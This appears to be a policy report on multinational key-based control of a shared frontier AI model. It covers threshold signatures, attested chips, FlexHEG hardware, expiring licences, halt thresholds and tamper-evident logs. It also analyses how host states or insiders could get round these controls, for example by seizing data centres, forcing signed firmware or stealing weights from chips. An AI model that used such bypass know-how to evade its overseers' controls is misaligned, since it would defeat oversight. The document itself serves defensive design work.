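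FROST, the signing method that Connolly and colleagues specify, produces a signature in two rounds. First, each signer publishes a disguised form of its random numbers. Then a coordinator sends out the message, collects a partial signature from each signer, and adds them up. Signers must never reuse a random number, because reuse can expose the key. The method is secure as long as fewer than *t* signers are corrupt, even if the coordinator is corrupt too.

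The result looks like one person's signature. A chip can check it against a single public key, which stays the same when members join or leave. But the signature doesn't show which six founders signed, so the project has to record that separately. If the founders mostly want to know who approved what, six ordinary signatures would be simpler and would identify the signers.

FROST doesn't guarantee that signing will finish. A signer can stop an attempt by refusing to answer or by sending a bad partial signature. The coordinator can trace a bad partial signature to its sender and try again without that signer. If three of the nine founders sabotaged signing and each failed attempt exposed at least one of them, the other six would succeed by the fourth attempt. FROST also wouldn't be secure against a large quantum computer. The project's interim treaty might run until 2045, so the project's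 hardware should be able to switch to another signing method.

Threshold decryption works in much the same way. The project encrypts a model's weights with an ordinary 32-byte key, then encrypts that key so that only the founders' shares can recover it. Six founders each compute a partial decryption, and combining these recovers the key. Their shares stay secret, so decrypting one model doesn't expose the next. But some machine then holds the key to this model, and the founders have to trust that machine.

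Members might go further and compute with a model that stays encrypted throughout, using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) demonstrates a more modest version. Narasimhan divided 235 lymphoma patients among three simulated sites and estimated how 100 gene measurements related to survival. The sites generated a joint key that no single site ever held, worked on their own patients' records unencrypted, and encrypted only the intermediate results. An aggregator averaged the encrypted results, and all three sites then helped to decrypt the average. After 112 rounds, every coefficient was within 0.00000024 of its value in the same calculation without encryption.

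That accuracy is impressive, but the problem was small. The European model, with more than 400 billion parameters, would have at least four billion times as many numbers, and training it would take far more than averaging. Narasimhan ran all three sites in one session on one computer and assumed that they followed the rules. A bad partial decryption would have corrupted the answer without raising an error. His scheme also requires every site to take part. If each of nine founders were unavailable a tenth of the time, all nine would be available only 39 per cent of the time. For now, threshold decryption is practical for a short key but far from practical for running a large model in encrypted form.

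### Changing the shares

A thief could steal six shares one at a time, taking one from New Zealand this year and another from Canada the next. Members can defeat him by refreshing their shares, which changes every share without changing the key.

In the small example, the members add a random line that is zero at *x* = 0, such as 5*x*. The shares 14, 0 and 3 become 2, 10 and 1, which lie on the line 11 + 8*x*. The secret is still 11. A thief who combined member 1's old share with member 2's new one would get 1, which is useless. (In practice the members generate the random line jointly, as they did the key.)

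When a founder joins or leaves, the members must re-share the key, which can also change *t* and *n*. At least *t* current holders each treat their share as a new secret and split it among the new group. Each member of the new group combines the pieces it receives into a new share of the same key. The members can therefore keep the key threshold in line with the treaty's voting rule as founders leave.

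Both procedures are flawed because old shares still work with one another. The old 6-of-9 set becomes useless only when at least four of the nine holders have erased their shares, leaving fewer than six, and no founder can prove to the others that it has erased its share. If six founders secretly kept their old shares, they could still decrypt any weights encrypted under the old key, whatever the new rule. To stop them, the project would have to encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy every copy encrypted under the old one, and copies are hard to track down.

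### Choosing the threshold

To withstand *f* hostile or absent members out of *n*, a project needs a threshold *t* greater than *f*, or the hostile members could act alone. The threshold must also be at most *n* − *f*, or the other members couldn't act without them. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1, so nine founders can withstand at most four such members, and only with a threshold of five. With a threshold of six, they can withstand three.

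The table assumes that each founder has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independent of the others. In the second column, failing means that the founder is absent when asked for an approval. In the third, it means that a thief or another government has obtained the founder's key share.

| Threshold of nine | Too few members to act | Enough compromised shares to use the key |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
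| 6 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.0000001% |

Six looks like a good threshold here. It cuts the risk of theft to about a fourteenth of what it is with five, and absences still block action less than 1 per cent of the time.

The numbers in the third column are far too small, though, because members don't fail independently. If all nine founders bought the same model of secure device and there were a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that exposed every share, the risk at a threshold of six would be about 2 per cent, roughly 300 times the figure in the table. Raising the threshold to nine would hardly lower it. Buying devices from several makers would help more, although the founders would then have to get the different devices to work together.

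The five English-speaking founders often act together on security. The other four, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, depend on American defence guarantees, so Washington could put pressure on all of them in the same week. That pressure would be harder to apply if the shares were physically out of reach, so each founder should keep its share at home rather than in an office next to the data centre.

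Listing the likely blocs is a better way to choose the threshold than multiplying probabilities. A threshold of six is the lowest that prevents the five English-speaking founders from opening the weights alone. Those five could still block the other four, who could block them only if all four refused. A threshold of four would let the other four act despite a refusal by the English-speaking five, but it would also let any four founders open the weights. For opening weights, being blocked is the less serious risk, because the founders can change their minds later.

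### Where the keys and the votes disagree

Forethought proposes weighting votes by equity but letting any six of the nine founders unlock the model weights. The United States could therefore veto major decisions but could not block the unlocking. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. Any of those 28 groups could lose the vote on releasing the weights and then unlock them anyway. Half of the project's chips would be outside the United States, so the group might also have somewhere to run the model.

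The key threshold can also be stricter than the voting rule. Under the draft treaty, the United States can pass ordinary decisions alone, including the decision to start a training run. If starting a run also required six key shares, the United States would need five partners to agree.

Forethought wants to split the key to stop the United States from taking the model for itself, and equal shares do this well. But the United States is unlikely to pay more than half the cost of a model that its allies can unlock without its approval.

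Weighted shares can fix this. The United States could hold four shares and the other eight founders one each, with nine of the twelve shares required for approval. The other eight hold only eight shares together, so they would need the United States, and it would need five of them, the same number the founders' count requires. The mathematics doesn't change, because a member with several shares just holds several points on the curve.

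The repair makes deadlock more likely, because nothing opens when the United States is absent or unwilling. If each founder is absent one time in ten, as assumed earlier, action is blocked 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent with equal shares. The chance of theft falls slightly, from 0.006 to 0.004 per cent, but the American shares become a much better target. The United States could spread its shares over four agencies, but all four would answer to the same president.

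Allocating key shares in exact proportion to equity would be worse. With one key share for each percentage point, the founders would hold 67 of the 100 shares, and the two-thirds threshold would also be 67, so every founder with a share would have a veto. New Zealand, with perhaps 0.2 per cent of the equity, wouldn't get a whole share. The members would also have to reissue the shares whenever somebody bought more equity.

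The four-share version seems the best fit for opening weights, if the founders do intend the United States to have a veto. It still leaves out the votes of outside shareholders, who hold no keys. The founders would have to accept that or give those shareholders a key share of their own.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet already has a key that depends on a group of people from many countries. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers detect forged DNS answers, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the Californian non-profit ICANN, manages this key.

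The root zone's key-signing key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware security modules at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven "crypto officers" must take part before a module can sign anything, and they must stay while it is active. Each officer keeps the metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, which holds a smart card that helps to activate the module. The policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344, so the PIN adds no real protection and the cards' security depends on who can reach them.

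Seven other people each hold a share of the key that decrypts the backup, and any five of them can combine their shares to recover the key. None of the holders may be affiliated with ICANN, with its subsidiary that runs the service, or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers and seven backup holders from 17 countries. Only three of the 21 are from the United States, and four have served since 2010.

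IANA usually holds a signing ceremony four times a year. The holders also serve as witnesses. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a holder's account, describes checking serial numbers and the seals on tamper-evident bags, and watching to see that the staff follow every step. Anyone can watch online, and IANA publishes the annotated script, camera footage and computer logs afterwards.

At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held in August, participants also prepared for a change of root key due on 11 October. They signed separate sets of records for going ahead with the change, postponing it and backing out of it, so that an emergency wouldn't require another ceremony. ICANN attributes the change to new security modules, which required a new key. The founders of an AI project should expect their hardware to become obsolete too, and plan how to move the key before it does.

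The ceremonies nearly failed in 2020. In February, a jammed safe delayed one for several days until a locksmith drilled out the lock, according to The Register (2020). Then the pandemic stopped the holders from travelling. InfoQ (2020) reported that the existing signatures would last only until the end of June. IANA (2020) considered drilling open the absent officers' deposit boxes, as it had done when two officers resigned, and asked whether it might have to leave the root unsigned. Kühne recounts that four holders eventually handed their credentials to IANA's staff, who signed enough records for nine months instead of the usual three.

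This was a sensible response, but it also showed that the threshold was only a procedural rule. Each module contains the whole root key, and one organisation runs the buildings that house the modules. IANA designed the sites so that it could operate them in a disaster without the minimum number of holders. Its staff could do the same without a disaster, though it would be hard to hide. That compromise is reasonable for the DNS, where a lapse in signatures would disrupt services around the world, but it would be a poor one for the nine founders because the organisation able to bypass the holders might be the one they wanted to restrain.

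*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 design on the website of the US agency that then oversaw the DNS root, would have come closer to what the members need because it split the root key itself among several operators. The system IANA adopted is easier to run, but a nine-country project can learn more from it about choosing key holders and conducting ceremonies than about withstanding a host government.

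### Lost shares and deadlock

With threshold cryptography, nobody can force access to the weights without enough key shares. If four of the nine shares are lost, the remaining five can't decrypt the weights, so the encrypted weights become useless.

IANA checks every year that each backup holder still has their share, and the nine founders would benefit greatly from a similar check. If each share had a 2 per cent chance of being lost in any year and nobody replaced lost shares, the chance of at least four being missing at once within ten years would be about 6.5 per cent. Replacing lost shares every year would reduce that to about 0.02 per cent. Replacing a share takes six working shares, so the founders shouldn't wait until the third loss.

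Keeping a spare copy of the whole key in a vault, or letting four members recover it in an emergency, would undermine the rule of six, because anyone who wanted to get around the rule would target the vault or the recovery process. It is safer for each founder to back up its own share at home. This makes that founder's share easier to steal but doesn't lower the number of founders needed.

Deadlock has the same effect as lost shares, except that it can end. A founder can also pretend to have lost its share, and the others couldn't tell. They could give it a new share, but it could refuse to use that too. So the treaty should treat a founder that doesn't answer within a set time as having refused, and should leave the threshold unchanged.

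Approvals signed in advance can make deadlock less harmful. The root key's holders do this when they sign records for backing out of a change. Before deploying a new version of the model, the nine founders could likewise approve a return to an older, safer one. But whoever stores these approvals can choose when to use them. Under IANA's policy, each signature on the root's records is valid for at most 21 days, and an AI project could also put an expiry date on every approval. If the founders failed to agree to renew an approval, it would lapse.

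### Signing without understanding

Six founders can all approve the wrong file, because they normally sign a hash, and nobody can tell by looking at its 64 characters whether it represents the model that passed its safety tests or some other file. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message so that they don't sign whatever the coordinator sends them.

Threshold approval can fail when signers are deceived about what they are approving. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to sign large transfers. The required number of people gave genuine signatures, but the thieves had tampered with the web page the signers used, so that it showed a routine transfer while their devices approved something else.

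Each founder should calculate the hash on its own computer, with software that the project's main contractor didn't supply. The request should name the model, purpose, data centre and expiry date in plain words, so that nobody can reuse the approval for something else. The signing device should display those words and sign exactly what it displays.

Making sure that the founders understand what they are approving is harder. The root key signs only one kind of record, and its holders follow nearly the same script each time. A decision to deploy a new model depends on pages of test results, and the smaller founders may have few people who can judge them. If five governments rely on an evaluation by the American contractor, the six signatures reflect only one assessment. The founders could pay for a second team of evaluators that answers to the smaller members and has its own access to the model.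 That would probably improve the decision more than raising the threshold from six to seven.

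## Making training, weights and deployment depend on the keys

The founders' vote isn't binding if a technician can start a training run without their approval. To make it binding, the project needs chips that won't start or continue a training run, decrypt the stored weights, or run the finished model unless the founders approve. In each case, founders in nine capitals have to know what a chip in a distant data centre is running.

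### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that runs a program in isolation. The chip encrypts the program's memory so neither the operating system nor the machine's owner can read or change it. Intel's older version, SGX, isolates a single program, and its newer one, TDX, isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). NVIDIA has offered similar protection on its AI chips since the H100.

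Remote attestation lets someone far away check which software such a chip is running. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip, and the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. A founder sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash, so the operator can't replay an old answer. The founder checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the program the members approved.

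A matching hash shows only that the chip is running the approved program, which may have flaws. The check also depends on the manufacturer, because anyone who controlled its signing keys could certify a chip that doesn't exist. Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial versions of this check, whose makers generally don't promise protection against a skilled attacker with physical possession of the machine.

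### Permission to train

A training licence could name the code, the data, the chips, the maximum number of operations and an expiry date. The chips would check the founders' signature before starting and would need a new licence to continue. Developers already save copies of the weights at intervals, so a run that stopped for lack of a licence could resume later, losing only the work since the last copy. The founders could also tie renewals to test results, so that if a model gained a dangerous ability, its training would stop until they had discussed it.

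*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to govern AI through hardware and gave multiparty control of training the lowest rating, "speculative", because no prototype exists. The review lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory doesn't respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add.

Threshold schemes resolve most of the question about keys. The treaty can name the signatories and count silence as refusal. If 100,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, waiting for signatures wastes $4.8 million a day, but this needn't be a serious problem because the founders can sign a renewal several days before the old licence runs out.

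No existing chip enforces the licence against the chip's owner. The low rating is therefore fair, although it is based on one author's reading of the literature, not a test.

### Releasing the key to the weights

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt a model's weights during training and an oversight body decides whether to release the key. In the nine-founder project, the oversight body would be any six founders. Some machine still holds the recovered key, but attestation lets the founders choose that machine and check its software before it receives the key.

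Suppose the founders want to run a new model at a project data centre in the Netherlands.

1. The operator writes and signs a request that names the model, the chips and an expiry date, and gives the hashes of the encrypted weights and of the program that will run them.
2. Each founder checks the request on its own computer, and six of them sign it.
3. The chips load the program into their trusted execution environments, without any weights. The program creates a new pair of keys, keeps the secret one to itself, and includes the public one in the chips' attestation.
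4. Each founder's key server checks that the attestation is fresh, that it comes from genuine chips on the list, and that the program is the one in the request.
5. Six of the servers each compute a partial decryption of the model's key and encrypt it with the program's public key. Anyone who intercepted all six messages would learn nothing.
6. The program combines the six parts to recover the model's key, decrypts the weights inside the chips and checks that they are the right ones. It then starts to answer questions, and it erases the weights and the key when the licence expires.

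Mithril Security, a company that makes privacy software for AI, has built a simpler version with one key holder instead of six. In its *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, an organisation lends its model to a borrower that it doesn't trust with the weights. The server at the borrower's site receives the model only after passing attestation. The demonstration used a small medical model on an Intel processor, so it provides little evidence about running a huge model on thousands of AI chips. Replacing one key holder with six would probably be easier than scaling up, because the cryptography already exists.

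### Permission to serve the model

Locking the weights doesn't stop people with legitimate access from misusing the model, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out. The founders therefore need a separate licence for the running model, setting out who may use it, with what safeguards, for how long and for how many questions. In Mithril Security's demonstration, the program checks with the lender before each answer that the user hasn't exceeded a limit. If the lender turns off its server, the program stops answering.

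A licence that covers only one program also prevents fine-tuning, because training a finished model further on a small set of examples requires a different program. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty controls on running models and found that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside the model. Fifteen of the twenty controls already rely on commercial technology, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model on its own machines. A host government that took over a project data centre would be in that position.

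Even a well-enforced licence leaves two gaps. A founder could save the model's answers and use them to train a model of its own. This technique, called distillation, can work with so few examples that no useful limit on questions would prevent it. The chips also can't detect what people do with the answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find weaknesses in a computer system and might want either to repair or to exploit them.

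The smaller founders might want a licence that nobody can revoke. In *flexHEG*, a talk on secure AI hardware, Dalrymple (2025) suggests that a country could run a model on its own chips but not fine-tune it, and that the country that granted access could not withdraw it. This would give Japan or the Netherlands a good defence against being cut off by Washington. But if the model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could switch it off remotely. The founders should offer such licences only for older models with a long record of safe use, though even these may have undiscovered dangers.

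### Weights are exposed while the model runs

Splitting a key protects the weights only while they are stored in an encrypted file. Once six founders have approved a deployment, the weights may remain in readable form inside chips for months. Requiring nine approvals instead of six would not stop a thief who can read those chips.

The main weakness of threshold control is that the weights can be exposed. A trusted execution environment reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. The weights are readable only inside the protected hardware, and the chips encrypt whatever they send out.

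Confidential computing now reduces chip output only slightly when it is configured carefully. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one server with the protection on and off. Turning it on reduced output by about 1 to 3 per cent with careful settings and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, so an independent test would be useful.

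Their measurements also include encrypted traffic between the chips in the server. This makes Ansari's statement two months earlier, that protected mode could not yet handle work spread over several AI chips, partly out of date. But large training runs use tens of thousands of chips in many servers, and a test on one server can't show how much overhead protection would add at that scale.

The project can also limit the number of places where the weights are exposed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping them in a few data centres whose security other states can check. Monitoring how people use a model is hard because it has to cover every running copy, and missing one may be enough to defeat it. The same paper warns that making weights secure against the most capable states could take many years.

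### Computing on encrypted or divided weights

In principle, the members could avoid trusting the chips by never giving any one machine the weights in readable form. One way is homomorphic encryption. Another is multiparty computation, which splits each number among several machines that each compute on their own part.

Suppose a weight is 11, and the members store 4 in Tokyo and 7 in Berlin. To multiply the weight by 5, Tokyo computes 20 and Berlin computes 35, which add up to 55. Real systems choose the parts at random and use remainders, as in Shamir's method, so that neither part reveals anything about the weight. A government that seized only the Berlin data centre therefore couldn't recover the weights from the numbers stored there.

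Besides multiplying and adding, a model has steps that are harder to split between the cities, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Neither city's part shows whether the total is negative, so the machines have to exchange messages to check, for huge numbers of values in every answer. Homomorphic encryption avoids most of these messages, but it makes each calculation much slower and has to replace such steps with approximations.

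In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce a single token with a seven-billion-parameter model divided among three servers. An ordinary AI chip might run a model that size 15,000 times as fast, at fifty tokens a second. Newer systems are more efficient. *EncFormer* (2026) combines the two methods and runs 1.3 to 9.8 times as fast as earlier combinations. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs a model 63 times larger in only 15.2 times as long. Even the best of these gains would close only a small part of that gap, and *SharedRequest* (2026) still describes the overhead of multiparty methods as too high for large-scale practical use.

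*Cachemir* (2026) tested models of up to eight billion parameters on one AI chip, using homomorphic encryption alone. The planned European model, with more than 400 billion parameters, would be at least fifty times as large as the largest of these.

Much of this research also protects a different secret, the user's question, from the company running the model, which already has the weights. In the two-party methods that Shen and colleagues set out to improve, the company computes with its own weights unencrypted. A shared project needs to hide the weights from whoever owns the machines, and hiding both the weights and the questions generally adds overhead.

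For the next few years at least, a project that wants to run a large model will have to use attested hardware. This reduces performance by a few per cent and requires some trust in the chip. The alternative requires almost no trust in the chip but slows the model by a factor of perhaps a thousand or more, which no government is likely to accept after paying a trillion dollars for a model.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

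Commercial trusted execution environments mainly protect a customer's data from the cloud company and its other customers, but the founders need protection from a government that controls the building. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposed chip design that could provide it. Dalrymple devised the concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it.

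Petrie and colleagues would add a small "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure to each AI chip. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that goes in or out. It checks licences, counts operations and encrypts the weights so that only other approved devices can read them. The enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside and can also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. This response is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

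How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the members want from it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that visible signs of tampering are enough if the members only want to check how the chips have been used. To guarantee how they will be used, the device has to disable itself before an attacker gets in. The nine founders need the self-disabling kind, because visible signs of tampering wouldn't deter a government that is openly seizing a data centre.

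Licences should expire because the owner of a chip controls what reaches it. If the founders send a command to stop, the owner can block it by unplugging the network cable. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that runs out unless someone renews it. Such a licence needs a clock inside the chip's enclosure, because the owner could turn back one outside it.

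A chip need not stop working entirely when its licence expires. In one scheme Ansari describes, it drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Under another option in the FlexHEG study, it falls back on a permanent set of basic rules, which might allow small jobs or a few approved programs. The founders could let an older, safer model keep running this way, so that a hospital using it would not lose it in a dispute. But the basic rules are hard to correct later, so any mistake in them could stay in the chip permanently.

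The technology is late. In a 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, its proponents hoped for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEG among the designs that lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would replace ordinary ones in advanced AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, the replacement would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

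In one quicker version, a manufacturer could change the firmware, the basic software inside existing chips, so that the chips need occasional authorisation to keep working. In another, engineers could replace a server's network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor, and protect the server with locks, seals and cameras. These measures would help against a dishonest employee but much less against a host government with months to work on the machines.

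### Who can change the rules

The founders will want to change the chips' rules as AI develops and people find faults in them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes storing the public keys of a group of states in each device, which accepts new rules only if every state in the group has signed them. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, but a majority of the states can extend it if they can't all agree on a replacement.

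Without the extension, any state could threaten to let everyone's chips shut down unless it got what it wanted. This threat would be especially serious from a state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. With the extension, the other chips keep working under the old restrictions, but the cheating state can veto any attempt to loosen them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make some governments reject enforced rules. They generally prefer chips that only report what they have done, so that if one state breaks an agreement, the others can respond at once.

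That may be right for a treaty between rivals, but a shared project needs enforcement more. If someone copied the weights and the members only learned of it afterwards, they couldn't get the weights back.

Requiring unanimity for new rules would let the founder least worried about a danger decide whether the project restricts it. A threshold of six would let the founders act despite up to three objections, but it would also let six of them write rules that slow down the chips in one country. The United States would probably insist on a veto for that reason.

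Dalrymple would also have the device store a list of public keys and a threshold, both of which a quorum could change by signing an update. A project could then start with one or a few governments and add more without replacing its chips. The nine founders will need such an update whenever a member joins or leaves.

It also creates a way for a bloc to take over gradually. If any two thirds of the founders can change the list, six of the nine can remove the other three, which lowers the threshold to four of six. Four can then remove two, leaving four members and a threshold of three. Three can remove one, and two of the remaining three can remove the third. Two governments would then control every chip without having broken any rules. Changing the list should therefore take more signatures than an ordinary update. Eight of nine would work reasonably well, because it would allow the removal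 of a member that had left the project but would not let six founders expel three.

Dalrymple wants updates that can permanently narrow what future updates may do, so that governments can make promises their successors can't break. For example, the founders might promise that no future rule will let fewer than six of them open the weights. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could support this in general. Someone would have to define in exact code what counts as a forbidden rule, and put that definition in a layer of software that has to be correct from the start, because nobody could ever change it.

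A minimum number of signatures seems simple enough for the device to check, since it only has to count them. A ban on rules that favour one country is far harder to check, because almost any technical limit affects some countries more than others.

### Moving to other hardware

One objection is that a member who dislikes the rules can use other chips. It might buy ordinary ones, keep its old ones or make its own.

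Aarne and Petrie reply that an international body could register chip factories, powerful chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies looked for hidden ones. Ansari notes that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make reasonably advanced chips. Some chips would still go unregistered, but Aarne and Petrie argue that small amounts of unregistered computing power are unlikely to produce the most powerful models. A state could also go back to making unrestricted chips, but that would take time, and the others could respond in the meantime.

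The reply is strongest for the project's existing weights. Only approved chips can decrypt them, so a member with many ordinary chips could not use the weights without first extracting them from an approved chip.

Key-based control is weaker against secret training. A member doesn't need the project's weights to train a model from scratch, and the founders are among the countries with the most chips and engineers. Old chips also stay useful for the most advanced work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation appears, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. Ansari adds that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the largest, but the methods are improving. Licences on the project's own chips can't prevent a rival project,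 so the members will still need inspections.

### Stopping a model

Stopping a model should require fewer founders than starting one, because a mistaken start may do irreparable damage, while a mistaken stop usually wastes time and money. But if one founder can stop everything, the model will rarely run for long. Suppose that each of the nine wrongly calls for a stop in one year out of ten, independently of the others, and that in a real emergency each has an even chance of recognising the danger and acting in time.

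| Founders needed to stop | Years with a wrongful stop | Emergencies in which enough founders act | Renewals needed to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99.8% | 9 |
| 2 | 23% | 98% | 8 |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | 7 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 75% | 6 |
| 6 | 0.006% | 25% | 4 |

A threshold of three founders for stopping looks like the best choice. It causes a wrongful stop about once in twenty years and works in nine out of ten emergencies. If stopping took six founders, as starting does, three out of four emergencies would continue.

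The 5 per cent figure is too high in one way, because it counts any year in which three founders make a mistake, even months apart. But a false report could alarm several governments on the same day, which makes the figure too low in another way.

The last column follows from using expiring licences. If a model needs renewals from seven founders to keep running, any three can stop it by not renewing, whether deliberately or because they are absent. If each founder missed one renewal in ten, too few renewals would arrive 5.3 per cent of the time. With weekly renewals, the model would have a 94 per cent chance of stopping by accident at least once a year.

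The founders should therefore automate the renewals. A server in each capital could sign one every ten minutes unless an official told it not to. If each renewal lasted an hour, a short network failure would do no harm, and a decision to stop would take effect within an hour. Dalrymple likewise wants chips to accept new rules about every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an emergency.

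The renewal keys should be separate from the keys that decrypt the weights, because renewal keys sit on servers that are always online and are easier to steal than key shares in a safe. A thief with seven renewal keys could then keep an approved model running but couldn't decrypt a new one.

If any three founders can stop a model, approving one effectively takes seven votes instead of six, because three objectors could stop it as soon as it starts. The three could also demand money or concessions in return for not using the stop. The founders can avoid these problems by making the stop temporary. Three founders could pause a model for two weeks, after which six could restart it under a licence that didn't need the objectors' renewals. Four could keep it off indefinitely, because the remaining five couldn't approve a restart.

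A pause should leave the encrypted weights intact. Destroying them is a separate decision and should require approval from at least as many founders as decrypting them.

### Seizure by a host state

Suppose the United States sends soldiers into a project data centre in Virginia. The other founders stop renewing the licences, and within an hour the chips erase the weights and shut down. The US government has encrypted files, one of the nine key shares, and chips that won't run. If these were today's commercial chips, it could install new software and use them for its own model, but with FlexHEG chips it would first have to defeat the enclosures.

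Ansari argues that tampering with thousands of chips would be too expensive even for governments, and that the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. This argument works fairly well for computing power but poorly for weights, because a thief needs only enough chips to hold one copy. The planned European model would take up about 800 gigabytes, which would fit on five of NVIDIA's B200 chips, with about 180 gigabytes of memory each. Stealing the model would therefore be practical even if the attack took weeks of laboratory work on each chip, although capturing a data centre that way would not be.

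The host would also have plenty of time to prepare. It could practise on chips of the same type bought elsewhere, and take the weights from a few project servers before sending in soldiers. Inspectors from the other founders should be able to check the servers without warning, and should count them.

A host might not need to attack the chips itself if their manufacturer is subject to its laws. NVIDIA is an American company, and the chips accept firmware that it has signed. The US government could order it to sign a version that ignores the founders' licences, or to certify false attestations. Ansari considers such interference with the supply chain a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

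Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two security processors made by different groups of countries, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Different countries could also make separate enclosures, one inside the other. This might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent. The expense would be worthwhile for the nine founders, provided the second processor came from a country other than the United States and NVIDIA agreed to let it control the chips.

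Spreading the data centres over several countries makes a seizure less attractive. If half of the computing power is outside the United States, a US seizure would still leave the other founders with that half, copies of the encrypted weights and eight of the nine key shares. Since six shares are enough, they could carry on without the United States.

The other eight founders couldn't carry on if the United States had a veto over the keys. Under the weighted scheme, the United States holds four of the twelve shares and opening the weights takes nine, so the other eight are one share short. The veto might persuade the United States to join, but it would also let the country disable the rest of the project after seizing its own part. The founders could prepare for this by dividing one extra share among the other eight, who could then open the weights if all of them agreed. But the eight could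 also override an ordinary American veto by claiming a seizure had taken place. The United States might refuse such a clause, but without one the data centres abroad would be much less useful as insurance.

Spreading the chips across several countries makes it harder for one state to capture the project but easier for some state to copy the weights. If data centres in five countries each run the whole model, any of the five governments could try to steal a complete copy. The project could reduce this risk by training in several countries but running its newest model in only two or three.

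It could also place half of a model's layers in one country and half in another, so that no host had the whole model. Generating each token would then require a round trip between the two sites. Between data centres near New York and London, that takes about 70 milliseconds, so each conversation could produce at most about 14 tokens a second. That is tolerable for people reading the answers but slow for a model working alone for long stretches. A host that seized its half would still have a good start on rebuilding the rest.

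## Keeping a log that no member can secretly alter

The keys control who can start a training run or open the weights, but they leave a poor record of what was done. A threshold signature doesn't show which six founders signed it, and an expired licence doesn't show what the chips did under it. If Japan suspects in June that someone used the model without approval in March, it needs a record from March that nobody could have secretly changed since. An append-only log provides one, because members can add entries but can't alter or delete them without detection.

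### What to record

| Event | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Approval or refusal | The request, each founder's answer, the expiry date |
| New data or code | Hash of the new version, who changed it, what it replaces |
| Intermediate weights | Hash of the saved copy, its place in the training run |
| Evaluation | The model, the test, the evaluator, hash of the results |
| Access to weights | The person or machine, the purpose, start and end times |
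| Deployment | The model, the program that runs it, the chips, the licence |
| Halt | Who ordered it, when, which chips confirmed it |
| Rule change | Old and new rules, the founders that signed |

Someone with something to hide will find it easier to omit an entry than to forge one, so the founders should make omissions easy to detect. Evaluators could log each test's name before running it, so they couldn't quietly drop a bad result. A training licence could require a saved copy of the weights every thousand steps, so a missing copy would stand out. The log should also include refused requests, because an operator might otherwise reword a request until six founders happened to agree.

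A halt should take effect before it is logged, since nobody should have to wait for a log server in an emergency. Approvals and access should be logged before they take effect.

Compressed models need their own log entries. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and the smaller file has a different hash. Sharif's draft technical standard for signing AI models cites research in which attackers succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time in hiding malicious changes in compressed models that passed all the standard security checks.

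An entry for the Dutch deployment described earlier might look like this (the values are invented).

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 |
| Time | 14 March 2031, 09:20 UTC |
| Event | Deployment approved |
| Site | Netherlands, data centre 2 |
| Model | Version 4, salted hash 9c1f… |
| Program | Hash 70be… |
| Approved by | Canada, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom |
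| Expires | 21 March 2031 |
| Earlier entries | 47,990 (evaluation), 48,102 (request) |
| Files kept in | Tokyo, Ottawa |
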